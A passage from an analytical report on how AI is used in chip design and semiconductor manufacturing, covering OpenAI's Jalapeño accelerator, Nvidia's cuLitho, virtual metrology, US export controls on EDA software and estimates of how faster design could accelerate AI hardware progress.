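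If AI saved two months in all, the nine months would have been 11 without it, still well below 18. Most of the time saved would then have come from other factors, such as Broadcom's experience, heavy spending and a new design that didn't have to work with older products. AI's share could be larger, since OpenAI gives no figure for the time saved in verification. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* also calls the extent of AI's use unclear.

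Jalapeño performed well despite its fast schedule. In OpenAI's tests on three open language models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as systems with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, and they still found Jalapeño ahead on work per watt. These results suggest that the design as a whole is good, but they don't show how much AI contributed to it. OpenAI has also sent the factory a revised version that, according to Shan and colleagues, delivers about 25% more performance per watt.

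Jalapeño taped out a month before Zang and colleagues wrote that no language-model agent had completed an industrial-grade chip without people. Engineers led the work on Jalapeño, so it is consistent with their claim. But its schedule reflects the models of 2025, and newer models may contribute more to the second-generation chip, which is already well into development. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware.

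### Nvidia's internal tools

Nvidia uses AI heavily in its own chip design. Its NVCell software draws the layouts of standard cells overnight on one GPU, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, which recounts remarks by the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally. The cells match or beat those drawn by people on area, power and speed.

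The comparison has a clear baseline of about 80 engineer-months, and the task is much like library characterisation. Each cell is small, software can check it quickly, and designers use it many times. But a cell library is only one input to a chip, so finishing it ten months sooner shortens a project only if the designers would otherwise have had to wait for it.

Numbers can also change when people retell them. Dally described PrefixRL's circuits as 20 to 30% better than human designs, but Nvidia's own publications report savings of that size as the best case, so the typical gain was smaller.

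### What the start-ups have shown

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, founded Ricursive Intelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) describes plans to train models that speed up accelerator design, but no finished chip. The founders' record at Google is relevant, though much of the evidence for it is private.

Huxiu groups Ricursive with Cognichip and Architect Labs as companies that want to deliver custom designs or chips themselves. It expects them to have trouble getting training data because chipmakers may see them as competitors. Agentrys, founded by the former leader of Nvidia's ChipNeMo project, instead wants its agents to run customers' existing tools. The agents would carry timing problems from the layout back to the RTL, the step where Hsu's agent had to stop.

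ChipAgents says more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its agents, which edit RTL, run simulations and trace faults. Two of these companies, Micron and MediaTek, have also invested in it. A deployment can also be very limited. In Huxiu's example of a typical trial, fewer than ten people share four or five licences and test the product on small blocks or old designs. The customer decides after 12 to 18 months whether to expand.

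### Repeat purchases and tape-outs

Customers know more about a tool than its press releases contain, so their later spending is useful evidence. Huxiu cites an expert interview about ADI, a chipmaker that pays ChipAgents $5 million a year plus token fees. The expert expected the token fees to rise from under $5 million to about $20 million, roughly what ADI spends with one of the big EDA vendors. A company is unlikely to spend that much more on a tool its engineers find useless. However, the expert is anonymous and the increase was a forecast.

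Renewals are less informative for Synopsys and Cadence. Together with Siemens, they receive more than 90% of EDA revenue, and their customers have years of scripts and design files tied to the tools. A chipmaker would probably renew its contract even if it never used DSO.ai. Separate sales of the AI products would be more informative, especially if customers bought them again for their next chip.

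A tape-out shows that a company trusted a design enough to pay for masks. That counts in favour of AlphaChip, which chooses macro positions itself. A tape-out is weaker evidence for a tuner like DSO.ai, because conventional tools produce and check the layout whether or not the tuning helped. A vendor may also count a chip even if the customer used the software on only one of dozens of blocks. To show that the tuning was worth its cost, the vendor would have to report how many customers tried it and then used their own settings instead.

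## Factory and laboratory evidence on AI in chip manufacturing

After tape-out, the factory has to print the layout on silicon, layer by layer, and get enough working chips from each wafer. Machine learning now helps with both, but the evidence is uneven. Outsiders can partly check mask design because it is a calculation, but only the manufacturers know most of what happens on their production lines.

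### Why the mask differs from the layout

A lithography machine projects an image of the mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. Light spreads out when it meets small features, and the optics collect only part of it, so the image blurs. Square corners come out round, line ends shrink, and neighbouring lines can merge. The newest machines use 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet light to print wires that may be only about 14 nanometres wide. In DCD's *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*, Nvidia's Vivek Singh calls such a machine a "$300 million camera" that still lacks the required resolution.

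Engineers therefore distort the mask so that the blurred image comes out right, for example by adding a hammerhead to the end of a line. Optical proximity correction (OPC) calculates these distortions. The software cuts the edges of every shape into short segments and simulates the image:

I = Σ λ_k · |M ⊗ Φ_k|²

Here, I is the brightness at a point on the wafer and M is the light leaving the mask. Each Φ_k is a blur pattern that depends on the light source and optics, λ_k is its weight, and ⊗ means blurring M with that pattern. A further blur accounts for the chemistry of the resist, and the printed edge falls where the resulting brightness crosses a threshold.

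If a line end would print 6 nanometres short, and each nanometre of movement on the mask moves the printed edge by 1.5 nanometres, the software moves the mask segment outward by 6 / 1.5 = 4 nanometres, unless that would make the mask impossible to manufacture. Neighbouring segments move at the same time and also change the image, so the software has to simulate it again and repeat the correction many times.

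Inverse lithography treats the whole mask as unknown and searches for the shape that prints best. The resulting mask can have curved edges and tolerate more variation in the factory, but the calculation typically takes about ten times as long as OPC. Even without inverse lithography, Nvidia (2024) estimates that a typical set of masks takes 30 million or more hours of CPU time, enough to keep 10,000 processors busy for about four months.

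### GPUs and neural networks in cuLitho

Nvidia's cuLitho software runs these calculations on GPUs, and most of its speed-up comes from the hardware change. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), from Nvidia and the Belgian research centre imec, measured the effect of AI separately in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*. They corrected 25 layouts for a 3-nanometre process. The table gives average speeds relative to a CPU program that corrected the masks only for perfect focus.

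| Correction | GPUs alone | GPUs and a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect focus only | 34 times | 57 times |
| Perfect focus and two out-of-focus settings | 14 times | 24 times |

A job that took 57 hours on CPUs would take about 1.7 hours on GPUs, and one hour with the network as well. Moving only the optical simulation to GPUs would at most double the overall speed, because the simulation takes about half of the running time. Nvidia therefore also had to rewrite the programs that combine polygons, find neighbouring edges and check the mask rules.

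The neural network supplies a first guess at the mask. It receives the layout, the image that the uncorrected layout would produce, and a map of how that image responds to changes in the mask. The team trained it on masks produced by 16 rounds of ordinary OPC, penalizing outputs that differed from those masks or failed to print the intended pattern. Ordinary OPC then starts from the network's guess and needs half as many rounds. The whole process is only 1.7 times as fast, presumably because some of the work lies outside those rounds. These figures exclude training time, which the team regards as needed only once for each OPC model and type of layout.

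This is a fairly safe use of machine learning, because a bad guess adds extra rounds but the usual simulation still checks the mask. Other researchers use networks to approximate the optical simulation quickly, or to produce the final mask directly. Errors can then reach the mask unless someone runs the full simulation afterwards. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that many earlier mask-generating networks worked on small clips but did not generalise to full chips.

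The team also printed test patterns at imec. The range of focus over which they printed properly grew from 59 to 80 nanometres, and the average error in feature width across focus settings fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. But the CPU masks had no correction for poor focus, because that calculation required too much computation. In perfect focus, the two sets of masks printed about equally well. The improvement therefore comes from a more thorough calculation that GPUs made practical, and there is no sign that AI found better masks.

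Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that, for a factory that processes 30 layers a day, the 57-fold speed-up would cut computing costs per layer by a factor of only 5.7 and reduce power from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts.

### What TSMC and Samsung report

In March 2024, Nvidia announced that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was moving cuLitho into production. Joint tests had shown speed-ups of 45 times for curved masks and nearly 60 times for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges. Nvidia separately reported a further twofold speed-up from generative AI. Samsung reports a 20-fold gain from cuLitho, and an Nvidia post gives "up to 25x" with its Blackwell GPUs, though the baselines for these figures probably differ.

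Nvidia (2026) gave a much smaller figure for TSMC in June, of a 20 to 50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. A 50% improvement in cost effectiveness means 1.5 times as much work per dollar, compared with 5.7 times in the estimate by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference. TSMC may still run part of the work on CPUs, or it may have used some of the saving for more thorough corrections. The newer figure is probably the better guide to the benefit in a working factory, though it doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that of the GPUs.

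### How defects affect yield

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−A·D)

A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A chip of 8 cm², about the size of Nvidia's H100, has 0.8 defects on average if D is 0.10 per cm². The yield is the chance of having none, which is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. If D falls to 0.07, the yield rises to exp(−0.56), or about 57%, giving 27% more good chips from the same wafers. The manufacturer gets these extra chips without building a new factory, which would take years.

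For a chip of 1 cm², the same improvement raises yield only from about 90% to 93%. Fewer defects therefore raise yield most for large AI accelerators. The real gain is probably smaller than the model predicts, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and companies can sell a chip with a few faulty cores switched off.

### Inspection and fault detection

Factories inspect wafers between manufacturing steps for spots that differ from the same place on neighbouring chips. A vision network can sort these spots into types, such as particles, scratches or wires that touch. This helps engineers find the machine responsible and protect later wafers, though it rarely saves the chips already damaged. Nvidia says its software has improved TSMC's detection of nanometre-scale defects and reduced the need to relabel images and retrain the network when the process changes. Its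 announcement gives no error rates.

Fault-detection software compares temperatures, pressures and gas flows from the machines' own sensors with those of normal runs and raises an alarm when they differ. Because faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one wafer in 1,000 has a fault, and the detector catches 95% of faults but also flags 1% of good wafers. Among 100,000 wafers, it flags 95 faulty ones and 999 good ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. Stopping the machine for every alarm would lose a lot of production.

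SK hynix (2026), the South Korean memory-chip maker, describes software that looks for differences between machines doing the same job, so that engineers can notice problems early. Since 2025, the company has also used GRACE, a program that estimates how much each input contributed to a predicted misalignment between layers. This gives engineers a starting point for finding the cause, but the company doesn't say how many faults it has caught this way.

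### Virtual metrology

Measuring a film's thickness or a trench's width takes time, so factories measure only some wafers. Virtual metrology uses sensor readings to predict the measurements for the rest, which lets a controller correct the process sooner. For example, if the model predicts that a film is 2% too thick, the controller can shorten the next deposition by about 2%.

SK hynix has used virtual metrology software from Gauss Labs, a company it invested in, since December 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports that the software had made predictions for over 50 million wafers and improved process variation by about 29%. The wafer count probably includes the same wafers more than once, at different steps. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0*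 adds that the predictions feed into process control for thin films and that yield also rose, but gives no figure for the increase.

Converting the 29% into yield requires knowing how close the process was to its limits. If the 29% is a fall in the standard deviation of film thickness, and the limits were originally three standard deviations from the target, the share of films outside them would fall from 0.27% to about 0.002%. If the limits were originally six standard deviations away, almost no films would have been outside them to begin with.

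Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, give a more detailed account. The team, from Samsung and two South Korean universities, predicted the width of etched features in two sets of real factory data. Machines age and engineers service them, so the relation between sensor readings and widths changes over time. The team's method, GRAPE, keeps a simple linear model fixed and adds two corrections that it updates after every wafer. One adjusts the weights of sensor features linked to past errors. The other tracks the recent average error, μ, for the whole process and for each machine and chamber:

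new μ = (1 − α)·old μ + α·latest error

If a chamber's widths suddenly rise by 1 nanometre and α is 0.2, this correction reaches 0.2 nanometres after one wafer and 0.67 after five. A faster correction handles extreme jumps.

The team sorted the wafers by time and held out the last 60% for a blind test. The table shows R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

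| Method | 899-wafer dataset | 5,798-wafer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, trained once | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Transformer network, trained once | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| AdaOTP, an earlier adaptive method | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GRAPE | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Models that don't adapt can clearly become useless, but GRAPE's R² of 0.96 in the blind test is less impressive than it looks. In an earlier test period on the same dataset, its R² was only 0.19, although its typical error was smaller (0.165, compared with 0.210 in the blind test). R² was higher in the blind test because the widths varied over five times as much, and most of the score came from tracking an abrupt shift in them.

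GRAPE also received the true width of each wafer before predicting the next, whereas a factory that measures one wafer in 20 would have to wait much longer for corrections. The comparison lacks a simple baseline, predicting that each wafer will match the last one measured. This might do well after a lasting shift.

A more complex neural network doesn't necessarily predict better. Han, Lee and Ko (2026), in *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, predicted film thickness on 804 production wafers from Intel. Their graph network had an average R² of 0.72, compared with 0.71 for a small ordinary network. With only 126 test wafers, that difference is little evidence that the graph network is better.

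### Engineers and algorithms on the same etching task

Before a factory can run a step, engineers have to find a recipe for it: the settings for pressure, power, gas flow and temperature that give the right result. They usually test around 100 combinations out of possibly trillions, and each test costs over $1,000. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, compared people and algorithms on this job in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023).

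The team built a simulator because real wafers would have been too expensive and too variable. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, and the simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes added another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Three senior and three junior process engineers played, and the best of them, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. Three versions of Bayesian optimisation then made 100 attempts each, starting with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The team stopped most of the others at $105,000 but let one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

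The algorithms did much better when the expert started the job. In this "human first, computer last" approach, the expert gave an algorithm early results and a narrower range of settings, and the algorithm finished the recipe. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median total cost was $52,000, about half the expert's cost. At the earliest handover point, most attempts cost more than the expert's work alone. Human experiments beyond the best handover point added to the cost without helping the algorithm much.

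Engineers were good at getting close to the target but had trouble meeting all six requirements together. They changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, while the algorithms changed many at once. The narrower range also raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%.

The case for combining people and algorithms is convincing, but the 50% saving may not carry over to other processes. The $105,000 figure comes from one person's single attempt, and the main hybrid runs all built on it. The team also identified the best handover point after seeing the results, whereas an engineer working on a new process would have to guess. The study measured cost but not time. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch while the engineers averaged four, so a cheaper search could still take as many days.

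*Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a later talk about the study, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive", so a test on real wafers would be much stronger evidence. The unaided algorithms failed for lack of data, and data is still scarce. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) had to build its model from about 14 fabrication runs. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms with some built-in knowledge of the process could take over earlier. Language models might supply that knowledge, as one did for accelerator design in the *AgentDSE* experiment, though etching may be harder to reason about.

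### Why factory evidence is thin

Only a few companies run leading-edge factories, and their process recipes are among their most valuable secrets. Han and colleagues left the thickness values off their chart for this reason. Choi and colleagues released anonymised features calculated from the sensor readings, but not the readings. Other researchers can therefore rerun their method but can't check how well the features represent the original signals. Mask design is easier to study in public because much of it relies on well-known optics, and researchers have datasets such as *MaskOpt* (2025).

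Factories also change many things at once. If yield rises in the year after a company installs an AI system, the cause may be new machines, a better recipe or more experience with the product. A company could separate these effects by using the AI system on half of its machines for a given step and comparing the two groups over several months. None of the announcements from TSMC, Samsung or SK hynix describes such a trial, though a manufacturer that found a large gain would have good reason to hide the details from competitors.

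## What export controls on design software have shown

A factory accepts a layout only after approved software has checked it, and most of that software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the US. This gives the US government a way to hold back chip design in China. Its controls on design software are part of a wider effort since October 2022 to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for advanced AI. If AI made good design software easier to write, these controls would be much less effective.

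### Why three companies have so much leverage

TrendForce, a market research firm, puts Synopsys at 31% of the world market in 2024, Cadence at 30% and Siemens at 13%, or 74% together. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined share at over 85%, but its figure also includes licensed circuit designs, emulation hardware and Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025.

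Estimates of the three companies' share of the Chinese market conflict. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) puts it at "nearly 70 percent" in one place and "over 80 percent" in another. The higher figure is probably right, since tech360.tv cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 82% for 2024. Stewart Randall, a consultant who helps Western technology companies sell in East Asia, wrote in TechNode (2025) that the share was over 90% in 2019.

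For some tasks, a single product dominates. Kundojjala and colleagues give these worldwide shares:

| Task | Leading product | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime | Over 90% |
| Checking the layout against factory rules | Siemens Calibre | Over 85% |
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS | 45–50% |
| | Cadence Xcelium | 40–45% |

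A rival needs the acceptance and cooperation of chip factories as well as a good program. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Calibre before they accept a design. About 24 months before production starts, factories also work with the large vendors to develop process design kits, the files that describe a process's components and rules. A newcomer without that early access could be two years late for every new process. At 3 nanometres, its software would also have to handle more than 25,000 design rules.

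Licences add to the leverage because they expire. Customers used to buy software outright and could skip the annual maintenance fee in a bad year. Between about 2005 and 2015, vendors moved most customers to fixed-term licences, and a customer who stops paying now loses access. A government that blocks renewals can therefore disable installed software once the licence expires.

### The controls from 2020 to 2026

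The first restrictions applied to particular buyers. US suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and since 2020 this requirement has restricted sales of design software to Huawei and some other Chinese companies.

In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, added a control based on technology. It covers software "specially designed" for developing circuits with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. The newest manufacturing processes use these transistors. The control took effect that October and did not cover tools for older kinds of transistor. The United States had agreed it with other countries, and the bureau argued at the time that export controls work best when several countries impose them. This matters in practice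 for design software because one of the three vendors has a German parent.

In December 2024 the department put Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, on the Entity List, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). The listing limits what Empyrean can buy from US suppliers, but it doesn't stop Chinese chipmakers from buying its tools and may encourage them to do so.

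The broadest control came in late May 2025, in letters to the three vendors. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), which draws on Cadence's filing, the letter to Cadence required a licence to supply EDA software and technology in two export categories, 3D991 and 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Because the test was location, it would presumably also have covered a foreign company's design office in Shanghai. The scope was unclear at first, and Synopsys stopped its sales in China, according to Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025).

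Synopsys received its letter on 29 May 2025 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). On 2 July, a second letter withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect as part of a broader trade deal, and Synopsys began restoring access. Synopsys also needed China's approval for its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which gave China some leverage. Wang reports in *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* that the software restrictions had prompted Chinese regulators to withhold that approval.

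Later that July, a criminal case showed how a ban on a particular buyer can fail. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling design hardware, software and circuit designs to China's National University of Defense Technology, a restricted military university. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, the conspiracy ran from February 2015 to April 2021, and Cadence supplied the university through an alias, Central South CAD Center. Cadence agreed to pay over $140 million, including a $95 million penalty announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The punishment came too late to keep the tools from the university, which had them for six years.

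The main rule of 2026, published on 19 November, covers data centres, chip exports and chip factories. None of the four changes summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new control on design software, but one affects chip designers. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule removes some ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. A Chinese company could therefore have all the software it needs and still be unable to get its chip made abroad.

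### The 34 days in 2025

The interval between Synopsys's two letters is the closest thing to a test of what happens when China loses access to these tools. Randall wrote at the time that Chinese users could keep running software they had already licensed. New sales had reportedly stopped, and customers had limited access to the support websites. Maintenance and updates would end when each contract did, so companies with contracts about to expire faced delays, while others had more time to plan.

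Few contracts can have expired during the 34-day interruption. If contracts typically last three years and their expiry dates are spread evenly, only about 3% would have. An advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months to go from RTL to tape-out, so the interruption covered 5% to 9% of one project. Hardly any design team would have had to finish a chip without the tools it started with.

The effect on sales is hard to isolate. Synopsys's sales in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. If the company had sold nothing in China for 34 days and never recovered those sales, its sales there would have fallen by about 9%. The rest of the fall must have other causes, which could include customers losing confidence and signing smaller deals afterwards. Synopsys's chief executive told analysts that expected deals had not come through because of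 the restrictions, but he also blamed problems at a large foundry customer (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Kundojjala and colleagues add that Chinese vendors were taking customers on older processes.

Cadence received a similar letter, but its sales in China still beat its forecast for the year. The forecast may have allowed for some disruption. Even so, the five weeks of restrictions seem unlikely to have done lasting damage to US vendors in general.

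Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. Primarius shares rose by over 22% in about a week, Semitronix by over 17% and Empyrean by over 8%, and then all three fell by 4 to 9% in a day. The Wire China reports that the ban helped domestic developers. This is plausible, but share prices only measure expectations. Chinese vendors were also gaining before 2025. They had 12.5% of their home market in 2022, according to a summary of the Reinsch and Junusova report by 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. The government wanted them to have 22% by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Chip Design Software Devs Receive Massive Government Support*.

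Huawei's experience better shows the effects of a long cut-off. The company has faced restrictions since 2020, and TrendForce reports that by 2023 it had worked with Chinese EDA companies to build and validate tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above. But Randall writes that Huawei's Kirin and Ascend chips still rely on imported design tools, and that Chinese companies use shell companies and other methods to get restricted technology. In five years, Huawei, a very capable company, found substitutes for older processes and workarounds for newer ones, and a smaller company would probably have managed less.

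Reinsch and Junusova argue that the controls undermine US leadership by pushing China to replace US technology. The controls do create this pressure, and Synopsys's managers have said that customers they can't sell to are turning to local suppliers. However, Chinese suppliers' share has grown slowly. The report's funders also include an association of design-software companies, which has an interest in fewer controls. In their summary, Reinsch and Junusova rate workforce shortages and weak enforcement as more prevalent threats to US economic security than Chinese substitutes.

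### How AI could help China replace the tools

Randall counts at least 60 EDA companies in China, more than in the rest of the world combined. Their tools cover about 70% of the categories but don't form a complete flow. The tools that have passed customers' trials are mostly for analog circuits or older processes. Empyrean and Primarius may claim to support 7 or even 5 nanometres, but only for part of the work.

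Chinese design software companies also have far less money to spend on research. Empyrean spent RMB 365 million (about $51 million) on research in one recent reporting period, which was 73% of its revenue. Synopsys spends about 34% of its $7 billion annual revenue on research, or $2.4 billion a year. AI that writes and tests code cheaply should help the smaller company more, because it has fewer engineers to do the same work.

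The best evidence that this could work is Yu and Ren's experiment, in which agents cheaply improved the synthesis program ABC. Chinese companies can also download ABC, OpenROAD and other open-source tools and build on them.

Chinese researchers are also strong in this field, as the work on placement and timing prediction from Peking University, Nanjing University and Huawei shows. A factory would still have to approve any tool built on this research.

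An earlier failure gives some reason to doubt that EDA software can be rebuilt from scratch. In the late 1980s Mentor Graphics, then the largest EDA vendor, tried to rewrite its whole suite. The new version arrived years late, in 1992, and was slow and full of bugs. Mentor fell to third place and never recovered. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that the code is too complex for any attempt to start over to succeed. Coding agents may weaken that argument, since much of the cost was programmers' time. However, Yu and Ren's agents struggled with entirely new algorithms.

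Another obstacle is that language models can't produce the chip measurements and customer feedback that design software depends on. A timing program is accurate because its developers have compared it with many manufactured chips, and Randall points out that EDA tools improve mainly when customers use them on real designs and run into bugs. Chinese factories can supply both the measurements and the customers for older processes, but most of the measurements for the newest ones belong to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. OpenROAD has a similar limit, with no reported tape-outs below 12 nanometres. AI is therefore more likely to speed up substitution on processes that China already runs well than at the leading edge.

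### How AI could deepen dependence

The agents that chip companies buy today mostly operate existing tools, many of them American. An agent that runs Cadence's software, like those in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, could make up for a shortage of experienced engineers in China while making its users more reliant on Cadence.

GPT-Synopsys goes further, because the model itself will be trained on one vendor's tools. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, told Nikkei Asia that the company is exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). Chen reports in *Semicon China 2026* that Siemens was promoting AI agents in Shanghai in March. If Chinese engineers came to rely on such agents, changing vendors would mean replacing both the agent and the underlying tool.

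Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features, such as the repeated runs of DSO.ai, can also raise licence use per project three to five times. A company that couldn't buy more licences in June 2025 could have kept designing by hand with the ones it had, but it would have struggled to run a large AI search. The next interruption could therefore do more harm than the last, even if it were just as short.

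The argument that incumbents' data will help them pull ahead is weaker than it first appears. Kundojjala and colleagues write that Cadence collects waveforms, timing reports and layouts on a common platform, so its AI tools improve with each deployment, but they don't measure the improvement. Synopsys has ruled out training GPT-Synopsys on customers' data. Incumbents can still generate training data by running their own tools on other designs, but a Chinese vendor can do the same with its tools. The Chinese vendor's main disadvantage is that its agents would be running weaker tools.

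There is no sign yet that AI has changed market shares in China. Domestic vendors made most of their 2019 to 2024 gains before coding agents were very useful, and Synopsys has not announced a Chinese partner. Synopsys may also have trouble signing up customers, since a Chinese chipmaker that builds its work around a Synopsys agent would depend on access that the US government cut off without warning in 2025.

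## How far faster design could speed up AI hardware progress

In the proposed loop, AI helps engineers design better accelerators sooner, developers train better models on them, and those models help design the next accelerators. Earlier technologies had similar loops, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips running better chip-design tools. That loop has run for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Whether the new loop would cause one depends largely on how strong it is and how long each cycle takes.

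### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the lithography-machine maker ASML, so the same factories produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

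| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making the chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

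Davidson and colleagues call their probability estimates very rough. The estimates assume that AI has already taken over all the work in a feedback loop, and they don't account for regulation or other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before hardware research, because hardware experiments happen in the physical world and much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies.

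Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Suppose a new chip does twice as much work as the old one. After six months of production, total capacity would be 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 times the original, compared with 1.5 times if the factories had kept making the old chip. After a year it would be 3 times, compared with 2. Doubling chip performance overnight would therefore make total capacity only 50% higher after a year than it would otherwise have been.

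Whether a loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* If r is 2, doubling the research makes chips four times as good. If the AI workforce then grows fourfold, it finishes the next doubling, which takes twice as much work, in half the time. If r is 0.5, chips get only 1.4 times as good, and if the workforce grows by the same factor, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

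For chip technology, they start from historical data in which r was about 5 for computing power per dollar. They assume that thinking, as opposed to equipment and materials, made up 60% of the research input, which lowers r to 3. They double it to 6 because better hardware also lets developers train more capable models, then cut it to 4 because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. They lower it again because experts warn of physical limits, but still consider r comfortably above 1.

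The 60% share is a weak point in the estimate. It may hold for a modest increase in researchers, but if AI multiplied the thinking a hundredfold while the number of laboratories and test wafers stayed the same, the lack of equipment would probably limit progress. The historical data also include years when shrinking transistors produced much larger gains than it does now. The estimate assumes that AI can do all the research at TSMC and ASML as well as the chip design, but so far the evidence for AI in factories covers much narrower tasks, such as calculating masks and predicting measurements.

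### How much time faster design can save

Suppose an accelerator takes 30 months, with 18 for design and 12 for manufacture, testing and building up production. If AI makes design ten times faster, the project takes 1.8 + 12 = 13.8 months and is 2.2 times as fast. Even if design took no time at all, the other 12 months would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.5. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

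where f is the share of the project spent on design and s is how many times faster design becomes.

The dates of two recent accelerators allow a more realistic calculation. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025 and that systems containing it were starting to reach customers ten months later, in August 2026. The table combines those ten months with a design time of 24 months, the top of the usual range according to Tom's Hardware and Huxiu. For Jalapeño, it uses the 16 months from first hiring to tape-out rather than the nine months OpenAI counts.

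| Case | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Speed-up if design is ten times faster | Speed-up if design is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 18 | 12 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Typical design time, then Rubin's path to first shipments | 24 | 10 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Jalapeño, to planned first deployment | 16 | 13 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Jalapeño, to the bulk of planned production | 16 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

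The last row is the most relevant to total computing capacity, because a few early systems add little. It also has the smallest speed-up.

AI may also speed up only part of the design work. RTL coding and verification take roughly 13 months by Huxiu's figures. If AI made only those steps ten times faster, they would take 1.3 months, and the 34-month project in the second row would take 22.3 months, which is about 1.5 times faster.

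Mistakes can cancel some of the gain. The first version of a chip is rarely good enough for production, and according to Huxiu, remaking a chip adds months of delay and costs over $10 million. If a rushed design needed one extra revision that took six months, the speed-up in the second row would fall from 2.7 to 1.8.

Shortening chip projects doesn't necessarily make releases more frequent, because companies overlap their projects. A company that spends 34 months on each chip and releases one every year has about three in progress at any time. If each chip took 12 months, the company could still release one a year. But its architects would have to predict AI workloads only one year ahead instead of almost three, which could be a large benefit.

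### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

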